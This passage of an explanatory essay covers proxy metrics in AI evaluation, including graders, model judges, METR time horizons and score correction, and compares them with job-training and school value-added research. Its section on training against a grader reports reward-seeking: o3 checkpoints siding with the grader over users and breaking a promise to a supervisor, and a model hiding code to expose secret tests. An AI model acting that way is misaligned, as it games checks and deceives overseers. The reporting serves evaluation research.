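Code that passes the tests is more likely to be usable for both models, with a correlation of 0.70 for the old model and 0.38 for the new one. The new model raises the pass rate by 20 points but produces 7 fewer usable pieces of code. An analyst with data only on the old model would have predicted 14 more usable pieces from the 20 extra passes, because passing appeared to raise a piece's chance of being usable by 70 points.

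Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule it out: the result improves as the proxy rises, the treatment does not lower the proxy, and treated cases do at least as well as untreated ones with the same value of the proxy. The example meets the first two conditions. It fails the third because 80 percent of the old model's passing code is usable, compared with 50 percent of the new model's, a difference that can't be seen from the test scores alone.

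A prediction can also be wrong even when the treatment affects the result only through the proxy. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that something unmeasured may influence both the proxy and the result. For example, people with stable lives may be more likely both to have a job 13 weeks after training and to earn well years later. A prediction based on their records would then overstate how much a program raises later earnings by getting someone else into a job by week 13.

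Reversals seem to be uncommon in the one industry that has looked for them on a large scale. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, who largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time. But Facebook found an exception when it stopped penalizing clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years.

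This is limited reassurance about AI graders, because the platforms usually compare early and late values of the same measure, such as daily use, whereas a test suite measures something different from what a software team wants. The workshop also listed changes to content quality among the cases where reversals are more common, and quality is hard for a quick grader to assess.

### Code that passes the tests

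The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to grade solutions to 500 real issues from open-source projects. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The study improved on METR's *Research Update* (2025), in which METR's own staff reviewed one model's work.

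The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. To measure how strict they were, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68 percent of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the rate of passing the tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Before the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

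The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI changes as often as good human ones and never accept a bad change. If they sometimes accept bad ones, the true gap is larger than 24 points. The gap also reflected more than style. Maintainers rejected some changes for poor code quality and others for breaking code elsewhere in the project or failing to fix the issue.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to check one solution, so the tests may reject other valid ones. METR found little of this in its sample. Maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 issues and found a valid change for only one of them. Nearly all the grader's errors therefore favored the models.

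The choice of grader also affects a model's measured time horizon. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon was about 50 minutes when METR graded with the tests and about 8 minutes when it used the maintainers' decisions.

These figures do not measure the models' best possible performance. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after review, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. Newer models may also do better. A maintainer's decision is also an imperfect standard. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examines 9,799 AI-written pull requests that people had reviewed, and cautions against treating acceptance as a measure of an agent's ability without looking at how the review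 went. A project may accept a change because a person repaired it, or reject one for reasons unrelated to the code.

### Model judges

When no test suite can check the work, evaluators often ask an AI model to judge it. These judges make mistakes, and they may make more for some systems than for others. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge whether answers met specific criteria, including some that a computer program could check. On one set of programming problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own as when the code came from unrelated models. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on those problems, with 97 percent of its judgments correct, so the ratio compares small numbers of errors. On a benchmark of medical conversations, self-preference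 changed models' scores by up to 10 points, which could easily reorder a ranking. In a test of instruction-following, a vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Some of what looks like favoritism may come from a judge's inability to recognize wrong answers. A judge that can't solve a problem may accept wrong answers to it from any model, and its own wrong answers tend to be on such problems. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, compared judges' verdicts on their own answers with their verdicts on another model's. Only 51 percent of the examples of self-preference in earlier findings remained statistically significant. Pombal and colleagues say their result holds after they control for the difficulty of the problem and the quality of the judge. For someone correcting a score, the cause matters less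 than how much more the judge overrates one system than another.

A judge's instructions can matter even more than the choice of judge. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge marked the same answers several times after seeing different sets of example verdicts. When most of the examples were acceptances, measured accuracy rose by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. When most were rejections, the judge stayed close to the human consensus. A company could therefore raise its published score, perhaps by accident, without changing its model. Using equal numbers of acceptances and rejections removed the inflation, but the judge still misjudged some answers.

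Leniency is most worrying where errors are dangerous. *CLExEval* (2026) tested AI judges of clinical reasoning, and even the least lenient, GPT-4o-mini, passed nearly half the answers that experts agreed were failures. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and the result may not hold for current ones, but a hospital would need to check before relying on an AI judge.

### Research that ran but did not answer the question

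The gap between a checkable step and the result wanted can be widest in open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and separate credits for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote as they would a submission to a leading conference.

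The agents did all the engineering. They fixed faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Humans only helped with logistics, extended the deadline and asked the agents to rewrite the papers more clearly. The agents would have scored well on a test of those steps. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had started with ideas similar to the authors', then dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent tried a few methods without success and concluded that no such method could work.

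The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. But it was too lenient. It mostly returned a "weak reject" where the experts saw clear failures, and it listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether these reviewers would have recognized a good one.

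Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had their own preferred answers to the questions. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Repeating one project with a different model and software produced similar failures, so a fault in the original software is less likely to explain them. The experiment used models from mid-2026 and is weak evidence of how later models would do. It does show that completing the engineering was a poor proxy for producing a research result.

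### What training against a grader adds

Even a well-tested grader can become less reliable once people use it to improve a system. Choosing the best of several variants by a noisy score inflates the winner's score, as the Arena calculation showed. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because it repeatedly adjusts a model to make highly scored outputs more likely. If some outputs satisfy the grader without doing the job, training makes those more likely too. Prentice's condition may then fail when an early version of a model is compared with a later one.

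A model that has learned to do the job and one that has learned to satisfy the grader are hard to tell apart, because they behave the same way whenever the grader rewards good work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by training two copies of a model on thousands of made-up documents in which the grader and users disagreed. In one copy's documents, the grader favored double quotation marks in code and users favored single ones. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. Neither style is better, so if each copy adopts the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader rather than users.

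They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. On average over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other authorities, the results changed much less between versions. This makes it unlikely that later versions were just better at absorbing the documents.

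Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it then needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents said | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
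| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any of these documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. It nearly stopped breaking promises when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, but not when they said that only leadership wanted it.

The trend was clear on two of the four main coding evaluations and mixed on the other two. The results come from unreleased model versions and invented documents, and safety training might have changed them. Still, the results are good evidence that training can change what a high score means.

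JTPA's centers also learned to raise their scores on the performance measures, but they could report a job at week 13 only if someone had one. An AI agent, by contrast, can sometimes attack the grader itself. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests.

### Correct the score with expert labels

Unlike training centers, AI evaluators can keep every output and have an expert look at it later. Expert checks on a random sample are enough to estimate the grader's average error and correct for it.

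1. Decide what counts as success and who is qualified to judge it.
2. Run the grader on a large number of outputs from each system.
3. Draw a separate random sample from each system, including outputs the grader would fail. Have the grader mark it, and have experts label it without knowing the grader's verdict or which system did the work.
4. For each system, average the grader's mark minus the expert's label, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. This is the grader's error for that system.
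5. Subtract the error from the system's score on the large set.
6. Calculate a margin of error for the difference between the corrected scores.

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the corrected score is right on average however bad the grader is, although a worse grader makes it less precise.

Suppose a grader marks 2,000 outputs from each of two systems, and experts label another 200 from each.

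| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's score on 2,000 outputs | 70% | 64% |
| Wrongly passed, out of 200 | 44 | 14 |
| Wrongly failed, out of 200 | 4 | 6 |
| Grader's error | (44 − 4) / 200 = 20 points | (14 − 6) / 200 = 4 points |
| Corrected score | 50% | 60% |

System A led by 6 points before the correction and trails by 10 after it, because the grader overrated A by 16 points more than it overrated the other system. The ranking reverses whenever this difference in overrating exceeds the original lead.

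The variance of each corrected score is

p(1 − p) / n + v / m,

where p is the grader's score, n the number of outputs in the large set, m the number of expert labels, and v the variance of the grader's mark minus the expert's label. For A this is 0.21 / 2,000 + 0.20 / 200, which gives a standard error of 3.3 points. For B it is 2.5 points. If the samples are independent, B's lead of 10 points has a standard error of about 4.1, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 18 points. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be an accident of which outputs the experts saw.

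With only the 200 expert labels, the standard error would be about 3.5 points for either system. Adding the grader's scores improves precision almost not at all for A, where the grader makes many mistakes. For B, adding them makes the estimate about as precise as one from 400 expert labels alone.

It is tempting to save money by estimating the grader's error on one system and applying it to both. Subtracting the same 20 points from A and B would leave A ahead by 6. A different method of correction can make the mistake worse. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the grader's sensitivity, the share of good outputs it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad outputs it fails:

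corrected score = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For A, sensitivity is 96 percent and specificity is 56 percent, which again gives a corrected score of 50 percent. If we use A's rates for B, B's corrected score is (0.64 + 0.56 − 1) / 0.52, or about 38 percent, and A's false lead grows from 6 points to nearly 12. With B's own rates, the formula correctly gives 60 percent.

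This also happens with real models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen |
|---|---|
| Known answers | +4.8 points |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity shared between the models | −33.0 points |
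| Prediction-powered correction, separate for each model | +14.9 points |

Only the last method identified the better model, and it overestimated that model's lead so much that its 95 percent confidence interval, from 5.9 to 23.7 points, excluded the true value. The judge was close to guessing on Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09, where 1 means no information and 2 perfect judgment. Fiedler recommends that evaluators report this sum for every model they compare, and make weaker claims when it is low or differs widely between models.

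The correction adjusts a score to match the experts' labels, so it carries over any mistakes the experts share. METR's maintainers rejected 32 percent of changes that their projects had once accepted, which suggests that expert labels also need checking. Evaluators can have two experts label some of the same outputs and see how often they disagree. Evaluators also need new labels for every new version of a system, because the Højmark results suggest that further training can change the grader's error, and labels from an earlier version may then correct the score by the wrong amount.

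## Adjust scores for the difficulty of the cases

Even if a grader marks every case correctly, a provider with easy cases will score higher than an equally good provider with hard ones. The usual correction is regression adjustment, in which the analyst predicts how each provider's cases would have done with an average provider, then credits the provider only with the difference between the prediction and the result. The method has worked fairly well for schoolteachers and poorly for Job Corps centers, probably because schools know much more about their pupils in advance.

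### Predict, average and subtract

The calculation has four steps:

1. List traits of each case that the provider could not have influenced, such as earnings or test scores from the year before.
2. Using cases from many providers, estimate how those traits relate to the outcome.
3. Predict each case's outcome from its traits, and average the predictions for each provider.
4. Subtract that average from the provider's average outcome.

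For provider j,

adjusted score = Ȳⱼ − P̄ⱼ,

where Ȳⱼ is the average outcome of its cases and P̄ⱼ is their average prediction.

In the earlier example, center A placed 80 of its 100 trainees and center B placed 50 of its 100. Suppose the only recorded trait is whether a trainee had worked in the past year. Across all centers, 84 percent of trainees who had worked find a job after training, compared with 34 percent of those who hadn't.

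| | Center A | Center B |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees who had worked in the past year | 90 | 20 |
| Trainees who had not | 10 | 80 |
| Predicted placement rate | 0.9 × 84 + 0.1 × 34 = 79% | 0.2 × 84 + 0.8 × 34 = 44% |
| Actual placement rate | 80% | 50% |
| Adjusted score | +1 | +6 |

B now leads by 5 points. The adjusted scores rank the centers correctly but understate B's advantage, which is 15 points, because A's impact was 5 points and B's was 20. Without training, 75 of A's trainees and 30 of B's would have found work, a gap of 45 points, but the predictions differ by only 35. A's trainees had better prospects than their work histories suggest, so A still gets credit for the remaining 10 points.

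An adjusted score compares a provider with the average provider, so a score of zero doesn't mean the provider had no impact. If no provider helped anyone, about half would still have positive scores.

The choice of traits in the first step matters because adjusting for whether trainees finished the course, for example, would penalize a center that persuaded more people to finish. In the second step, comparing trainees within the same center is safer. If the best centers attract applicants with more schooling, an analyst who compares center averages will attribute some of the centers' quality to schooling and then subtract it.

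The earlier algebra shows how good the predictions have to be. Adjustment replaces Y0 with U, the part of Y0 that the traits fail to predict. If the traits are unrelated to impact,

Cov(adjusted score, impact) = Var(impact) + Cov(U, impact).

Suppose again that Y0 has a standard deviation of 20 points and impact one of 5, and that U and impact are uncorrelated.

| Share of variation in Y0 that the traits predict | Correlation between adjusted score and impact |
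|---|---|
| None | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 75% | 0.45 |
| 95% | 0.75 |

The score remains a weak guide to impact even when traits predict half the variation. If U and impact are negatively correlated, even very good predictions may not be enough.

### Shrink the noisy estimates

Small providers tend to appear at both the top and the bottom of any ranking, because a few lucky or unlucky cases can move their averages a long way. Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each estimate toward the overall mean, and it pulls hardest on the noisiest estimates. The share of the estimate that survives is

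r = τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where τ is the standard deviation of true performance across providers and σ is the standard error of this provider's estimate. The same fraction gave the real share of a winner's lead on Chatbot Arena.

Suppose true placement performance has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across centers. The standard error of a placement rate near 50 percent is about 50 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of trainees.

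| | Small center | Large center |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 25 | 400 |
| Adjusted score | +12 | +6 |
| Standard error | 10 | 2.5 |
| Share that survives (r) | 25 / 125 = 0.2 | 25 / 31.25 = 0.8 |
| Shrunken score | +2.4 | +4.8 |

The small center scored higher, but the large one is probably better. To estimate τ², the analyst subtracts the average squared standard error from the variance of the adjusted scores.

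Shrinkage makes predictions more accurate on average, but it is somewhat unfair to excellent small centers, which will look ordinary until they have served more people. It also doesn't correct bias, so if a large center's trainees have unrecorded advantages, its score will be precise but too high.

### Adjusted targets, from JTPA to WIOA

JTPA adjusted the target instead of the score, which has much the same effect. The Labor Department used a regression to estimate how participants' traits and local conditions affected each measure. If the share of welfare recipients among a center's participants was 20 percentage points above average, and the regression associated each additional point with a placement rate 0.2 points lower, the center's placement target fell by 4 points.

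WIA replaced this model in 2000 with targets that states negotiated with the federal government. A negotiated target does not necessarily fall when a state enrolls people with worse prospects, so the change gave local staff more reason to avoid hard cases. This fits what the GAO found about selection under WIA.

Under WIOA, a state and the federal government negotiate a target for each of six indicators before the program year. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Negotiations and Sanctions Guidance for the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act* (2025) lists the indicators: employment in the second and fourth quarters after exit, median earnings in the second quarter, credentials, skill gains, and the share of employed participants who stay with the same employer. A statistical model of participants' traits and the local economy informs the negotiation. The negotiators also consider factors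 such as other states' targets and whether the target promotes continuous improvement, according to the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development's *Setting Negotiated and Adjusted Levels of Performance* (2026).

After the year ends, the government runs the model again with the people the state actually served and the economy it actually had. The difference between the new estimate and the old one is the adjustment factor:

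adjusted target = negotiated target + (estimate after the year − estimate before the year).

The score is the actual result divided by the adjusted target. The government first updates the model's coefficients with newer data but leaves out the year under review, so that a state's results can't influence its own target. The department's page *WIOA Negotiations and Sanction Guidance* lists the models for program years 2026 and 2027.

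In a worked example from the U.S. Department of Labor, a state negotiates a target of 47 percent, and the model's estimate before the year is 50 percent. After the year, the estimate rises to 52 percent, so the target rises by the same 2 points, to 49 percent. The state achieves 52 percent and scores 52 / 49, or about 106 percent. But 52 percent is also the model's estimate for an average performer with those participants. The state beat its target only because the negotiated target was 3 points below the model's first estimate, and the year-end adjustment kept that gap.

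The federal rule *When are sanctions applied for failure to achieve adjusted levels of performance* (eCFR) sets two thresholds for scores, which are percentages of the adjusted target. A state fails if its average score for a program or for an indicator falls below 90 percent, or if any single score falls below 50 percent. A state that fails must accept technical assistance, and it faces sanctions if it fails in the same way two years in a row. The second threshold is very lenient. With an adjusted target of 49 percent, a state would fail on that indicator alone only if its result fell below 24.5 percent.

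### Why adjustment did not rescue the Job Corps ratings

A lack of adjustment could have explained why Job Corps ratings didn't track impacts. In the mid-1990s the program compared most measures with a single national standard, and adjusted only the GED and wage standards, to allow for state GED requirements and local wages. Fortson and Schochet therefore adjusted all the ratings themselves, once with the traits on the program's intake form, to see what the government could achieve with the data it had, and once with a detailed survey of students' work, schooling, arrests and drug use. Both versions also included data on students' home areas.

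Adjusting the scores using the survey moved 48 of the 100 centers to a different third of the overall ranking, including four that rose from the bottom third to the top and four that fell from the top to the bottom. Half the centers had original ratings between 104 and 114 percent of their targets, so small corrections could reorder them.

The adjusted ranking was no better at identifying the centers with the largest impacts. The correlation between the overall rating and the impact on 1998 earnings was −0.09 before adjustment and −0.11 after it, with either set of traits. For the GED rating, the correlation went from −0.28 to −0.32 with the survey traits and to −0.23 with the intake-form traits.

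Fortson and Schochet's analysis suggests four conditions for adjustment to help:

- The recorded traits must predict how people would have fared without the program.
- Unrecorded differences between providers' cases must be small or unrelated to outcomes.
- The short-run score must be related to the long-run result.
- Providers must differ in their true impacts.

The first condition held only in part. Traits recorded in the survey accounted for 55 percent of the variation between centers in the control group's 1998 earnings, and traits recorded on the intake form accounted for 58 percent. But the form and the area data supplied roughly 50 variables for 100 centers, and 50 irrelevant variables would account for about half the variation by chance. After a standard correction for the number of variables, the figures fall to 46 percent for the survey and 9 percent for the form. The government's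 data were therefore much less useful than the 58 percent figure suggested, and adjusting for them probably removed some real differences in the centers' performance along with differences in the difficulty of their cases.

Schochet and Fortson (2014) mainly blame failures of the second and third conditions: the centers' students probably differed in ways nobody had recorded, and the ratings were weakly related to later outcomes. Even a student's hourly wage at placement had a correlation of only 0.30 with later earnings. Adjustment can't fix a weak proxy, because the adjusted score is still based on the wrong measure.

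Noise in the estimated impacts may also have hidden some success. Among the 40 centers with at least 100 people in the follow-up sample, the adjusted placement rating had a correlation of 0.27 with the impact on 1998 earnings, significant at the 10 percent level. But seven of the 70 correlations, including this one, reached that level, which is the number expected by chance. The most promising result was a correlation of 0.48 between the adjusted wage rating and the impact on receiving any education or training.

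A center's impact may also be the wrong standard for judging its managers. Hong, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Organizational Effectiveness*, point out that impact depends on the alternatives nearby. An excellent center in a city with many good training programs may show little impact because the control group also does well, while a mediocre center in a place with no alternatives may show a large one. They propose comparing each center with others in similar local conditions, using the control group's outcomes to account for unrecorded conditions. This is a sensible way to judge managers, but a government deciding where to spend money still needs to know the impact itself, since an excellent center adds little if its students would have done as well elsewhere. The method also needs a randomized trial at every site, so it can't replace routine adjustment.

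### Why adjustment works better in schools

Schools have each pupil's score from a similar test the year before, and job-training centers have no equivalent. That score reflects ability, home life, earlier teaching and much else that intake forms don't record. Value-added models predict each pupil's score from earlier scores and other traits, then attribute the average difference between actual and predicted scores to the teacher or school.

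To test such a model, researchers compare its predictions with what happens when chance decides who teaches whom. They regress pupils' later scores on the shrunken value-added of the teacher they received. The slope is the forecast coefficient:

λ = Cov(later score, predicted value-added) / Var(predicted value-added).

Suppose the model predicts that one teacher will raise scores by 10 points more than another. If pupils randomly assigned to the first teacher do score 10 points higher, λ is 1 and the prediction is right on average. If they score only 6 points higher, λ is 0.6 and the predicted differences between teachers are too large. The estimates have to be shrunk before this test, because noise would otherwise push λ below 1 even without bias.

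Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger ran this test in *Estimating Teacher Impacts on Student Achievement* (2008). They estimated value-added for teachers in Los Angeles, then randomly assigned classrooms within 78 pairs of teachers. Models that controlled for pupils' earlier scores gave unbiased predictions. But the experiment was small and covered only teachers whose classes principals were willing to swap. The gains also faded by about half in each of the next two years, so an unbiased prediction of this year's score is an imperfect guide to lasting benefit.

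Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff (2014), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, used a much larger sample without random assignment. If value-added measures a teacher's effect, scores should rise by the predicted amount when a teacher with high value-added moves to a new school or grade. In a large urban district, they rose by about 97% of that amount. A companion paper found that pupils of high-value-added teachers were more likely to attend college and earned more as adults, which is some evidence that test scores are a reasonable proxy.

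Jesse Rothstein (2017) reproduced these results in North Carolina but rejected the conclusion. He found that when better teachers arrived, the incoming pupils also tended to have scored higher the year before, when those teachers should not have affected them. After adjusting for this, he estimated that the variance of the bias was perhaps 10 to 35 percent as large as the variance of teachers' true effects. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff replied that the pattern was partly mechanical, because last year's scores also go into the estimates of value-added, so an unusually good year at a school can raise both, and because some teachers who change grades have taught the same pupils before. They and Rothstein disagree about how much of the pattern this explains. But even on Rothstein's figures, value-added measures teachers' effects far better than the adjusted ratings measured those of Job Corps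 centers.

Admission lotteries offer a cleaner test because applicants who lose the lottery serve as a control group. Joshua Angrist, Peter Hull, Parag Pathak and Christopher Walters (2017) used Boston's lotteries in *Leveraging Lotteries for School Value-Added*. A model with a forecast coefficient of 1 could still overrate some schools and underrate others, because the coefficient only shows that predictions are right on average, so they also checked whether the predictions held for each lottery. They found that conventional estimates were biased but still useful. In simulations, decisions based on models that included earlier scores raised achievement substantially.

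Angrist and colleagues then used the lotteries to improve the estimates. Lottery results are unbiased but noisy, and they exist only for schools with more applicants than places. Regression estimates are precise and cover every school, but they contain bias. The lotteries reveal how large that bias typically is, which tells the analyst how much weight to give each source. Suppose the regression puts a school at +8 with a typical bias of 4 points, and its lottery puts it at +2 with a standard error of 6. Weighting each by the inverse of its squared error gives

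(8/16 + 2/36) / (1/16 + 1/36) ≈ 6.2.

An AI company could likewise randomize a few kinds of task, use them to estimate how far its adjusted success rates are usually off, and correct the rates for the other kinds.

### Style and substance on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena's operators introduced an adjustment called style control in August 2024, out of concern that voters might prefer long, heavily formatted answers whatever their content. It adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

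log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ × (style of A − style of B).

The style terms cover the answer's length and its use of headings, bold text and lists, each with its own γ. Length had by far the largest effect. The adjustment moved GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini down the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet up.

Suppose model A wins 60 percent of its contests against model B, a lead of about 70 points on Arena's scale. If A's answers are longer, and that difference alone would give a model a 60 percent win rate against an equally strong one, adjusting for length reduces the lead to zero.

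The provider chooses a model's style, unlike the traits that a value-added model adjusts for. A longer answer may be better because it includes a step that the shorter one left out, and style control then removes part of what the reader wanted. Adjusting a training center's score for whether people finished the course makes the same mistake. The style-adjusted ranking shows only how the models would compare if their answers looked alike. A buyer should look at both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings, and a large difference between them is a reason to read some answers.

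### When models attempt different tasks

On a benchmark where every model attempts the same tasks, there is no case mix to adjust for. But evaluators add new tasks, retire old ones and sometimes test a model on only some of them. An item-response model, a method from educational testing, handles this by estimating the difficulty of tasks and the ability of models together. In its simplest form, for model j and task i,

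log-odds of success = abilityⱼ − difficultyᵢ.

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a task in place of one of the competitors.

Suppose model A solves 80 percent of a set of easy tasks, and model B solves 50 percent of a set of hard ones. A has the higher raw score. But a third model, C, attempted both sets and solved 80 percent of the easy tasks and 20 percent of the hard ones. Its odds of success were 4:1 on the easy tasks and 1:4 on the hard ones, a 16-fold drop. B's odds on the hard tasks are 1:1, so if the same factor applies, its odds on the easy tasks should be 16:1. That is a success rate of about 94 percent, compared with A's 80 percent, so B is the stronger model. Without C or some other overlap between the two sets of results, we couldn't tell whether B was better or its tasks were easier than they looked.

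The calculation assumes that one number describes each model's ability. It can give the wrong answer if a model is strong at mathematics and weak at web design, or if a developer trained the model on some of the tasks. C's results would then be a poor guide to how B would do on the easy set.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizons add a scale that people can understand. The difficulty of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it, t, and METR's original method fits a separate curve for each AI system:

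log-odds of success = α − β × log₂ t.

The log-odds are zero when success is 50 percent, so the horizon is the time at which log₂ t = α / β. If α is 4.2, β is 0.6 and time is in minutes, then log₂ t = 7 and the horizon is 128 minutes. For 80 percent success the log-odds must be 1.39, and the horizon falls to about 26 minutes.

Only two numbers determine each system's curve, so its top and bottom can't move separately. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) acknowledges that better performance on tasks a system usually fails can lower its 80 percent horizon. Suppose a new version solves a few more very long tasks and the best fit changes to α = 3 and β = 0.4. The 50 percent horizon rises to about 181 minutes, but the 80 percent horizon falls to about 16, even if the system does no worse on short tasks.

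A deeper assumption is that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve shared by all the systems. In one version, they also gave each task its own difficulty, so two one-hour tasks could differ.

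They found that difficulty hardly rises as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes, and increases almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. A small gain in ability can raise a system's horizon from 2 minutes to 30.

Their estimates predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, while the estimates for the strongest systems hardly changed. For some of these mid-range systems, letting AI difficulty differ from human time moved results outside METR's margins of error, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) had described as unlikely.

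None of this overturns the exponential trend in horizons, which Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute. When they rescaled their ability estimates to match METR's horizons, the two were almost identical (R² = 0.996). METR's chart is therefore a good record of which systems are more capable, but its labels in minutes are less reliable, at least in the flat stretch. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) is also reassuring, since new estimates for 14 models on a larger set of tasks mostly fell within the earlier margins of error.

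METR typically runs each system eight times on a task, which gives much less information than running it once on each of eight tasks. If the attempts were independent, about 60 percent of the sets of eight would be all successes or all failures, but Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 percent were.

The human times are another source of error. Usually about four people attempt a task, and METR averages only the times of those who succeed, so a hard task that only the fastest can finish may look shorter than it is. For 29 percent of tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's judgment. A systematic error in these times would shift the horizons, as ErnestScribbler's calculation showed. An error that is the same at every task length would move all the horizons together and leave the growth rate unchanged, but one that grows with task length would also make the growth rate wrong.

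*BRIDGE* (2026) instead estimates the difficulty of tasks from AI systems' results, then uses METR's timed tasks to convert difficulty into human time. This gives estimates of human time for new tasks without timing people on them. But the estimates can't be used to test whether human time predicts AI difficulty, because the conversion assumes that it does. They also depend on the relationship holding beyond the timed tasks. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the same pattern for longer ones.

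Even a perfect curve would describe only the tasks in the set. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that these tasks are unlike real work, and adjusting scores for difficulty cannot resolve that objection.

### Reasons nobody recorded

Adjusting scores can remove the influence of a trait only if somebody recorded it. The people who choose cases usually know things that aren't recorded. For example, a caseworker notices that an applicant arrived early and well prepared, or a programmer suspects that a bug is simple before writing a one-line request to fix it.

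Suppose two teams use the same coding agent on bugs that the records describe identically. The agent fixes 90 percent of bugs that produce a clear error message and 30 percent of the others, but the records don't mention error messages. One team hands over equal numbers of both kinds, and the agent fixes 60 percent of them. The other team has learned which bugs the agent can fix, so 80 percent of the bugs it hands over have clear messages, and the agent fixes 78 percent. The success rate predicted from the records is the same for both teams, so adjusting for it leaves an 18-point gap even though the agent is the same.

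Adding more cases doesn't correct the false 18-point difference, and it makes the difference look more certain by narrowing the margin of error. Adjustment can also change whom centers select. A center that gets a lower target for enrolling high school dropouts has less reason to avoid them, but it still gains by choosing the most promising ones.

A company can record some of these hunches by asking users, before the agent starts, how likely they think it is to succeed. The analyst can then include their answers among the traits. This should work better than adjusting for the text of the request alone, because it captures part of what the user knew. But it gives no information about tasks that users never considered giving to the agent.

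## Measure impact with random assignment

Statistical adjustment fails when people choose cases for reasons nobody recorded. Random assignment avoids this problem because those reasons can't influence who receives the treatment. If a coin flip decides whether a programmer may use an AI agent on each bug, the bugs the programmer suspects are easy will be split about evenly between the two groups. The evaluator can then estimate the impact by subtracting one group's average outcome from the other's, as the JTPA and Job Corps researchers did. The design still needs care, because people can select cases before the coin flip or drop out after it.

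### What to randomize

An evaluator can randomly assign access to an AI tool by task, user, team or site. Randomizing by task is the most precise, because each user does some tasks with the tool and some without, so differences between users largely cancel out. But it works only if using or not using the tool on one task doesn't affect the result of another. For example, a programmer who does a task without AI on Monday may learn how a piece of software works, and so finish Tuesday's AI task faster.

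Randomizing users removes that problem but leaves spillovers between colleagues. Suppose two programmers each need 10 hours for a week's tasks. One gets an AI tool and finishes in 8 hours, but writes so much code that the other, who has to review it, needs 11. Comparing the two suggests that AI saves 3 hours, although together they saved only 1.

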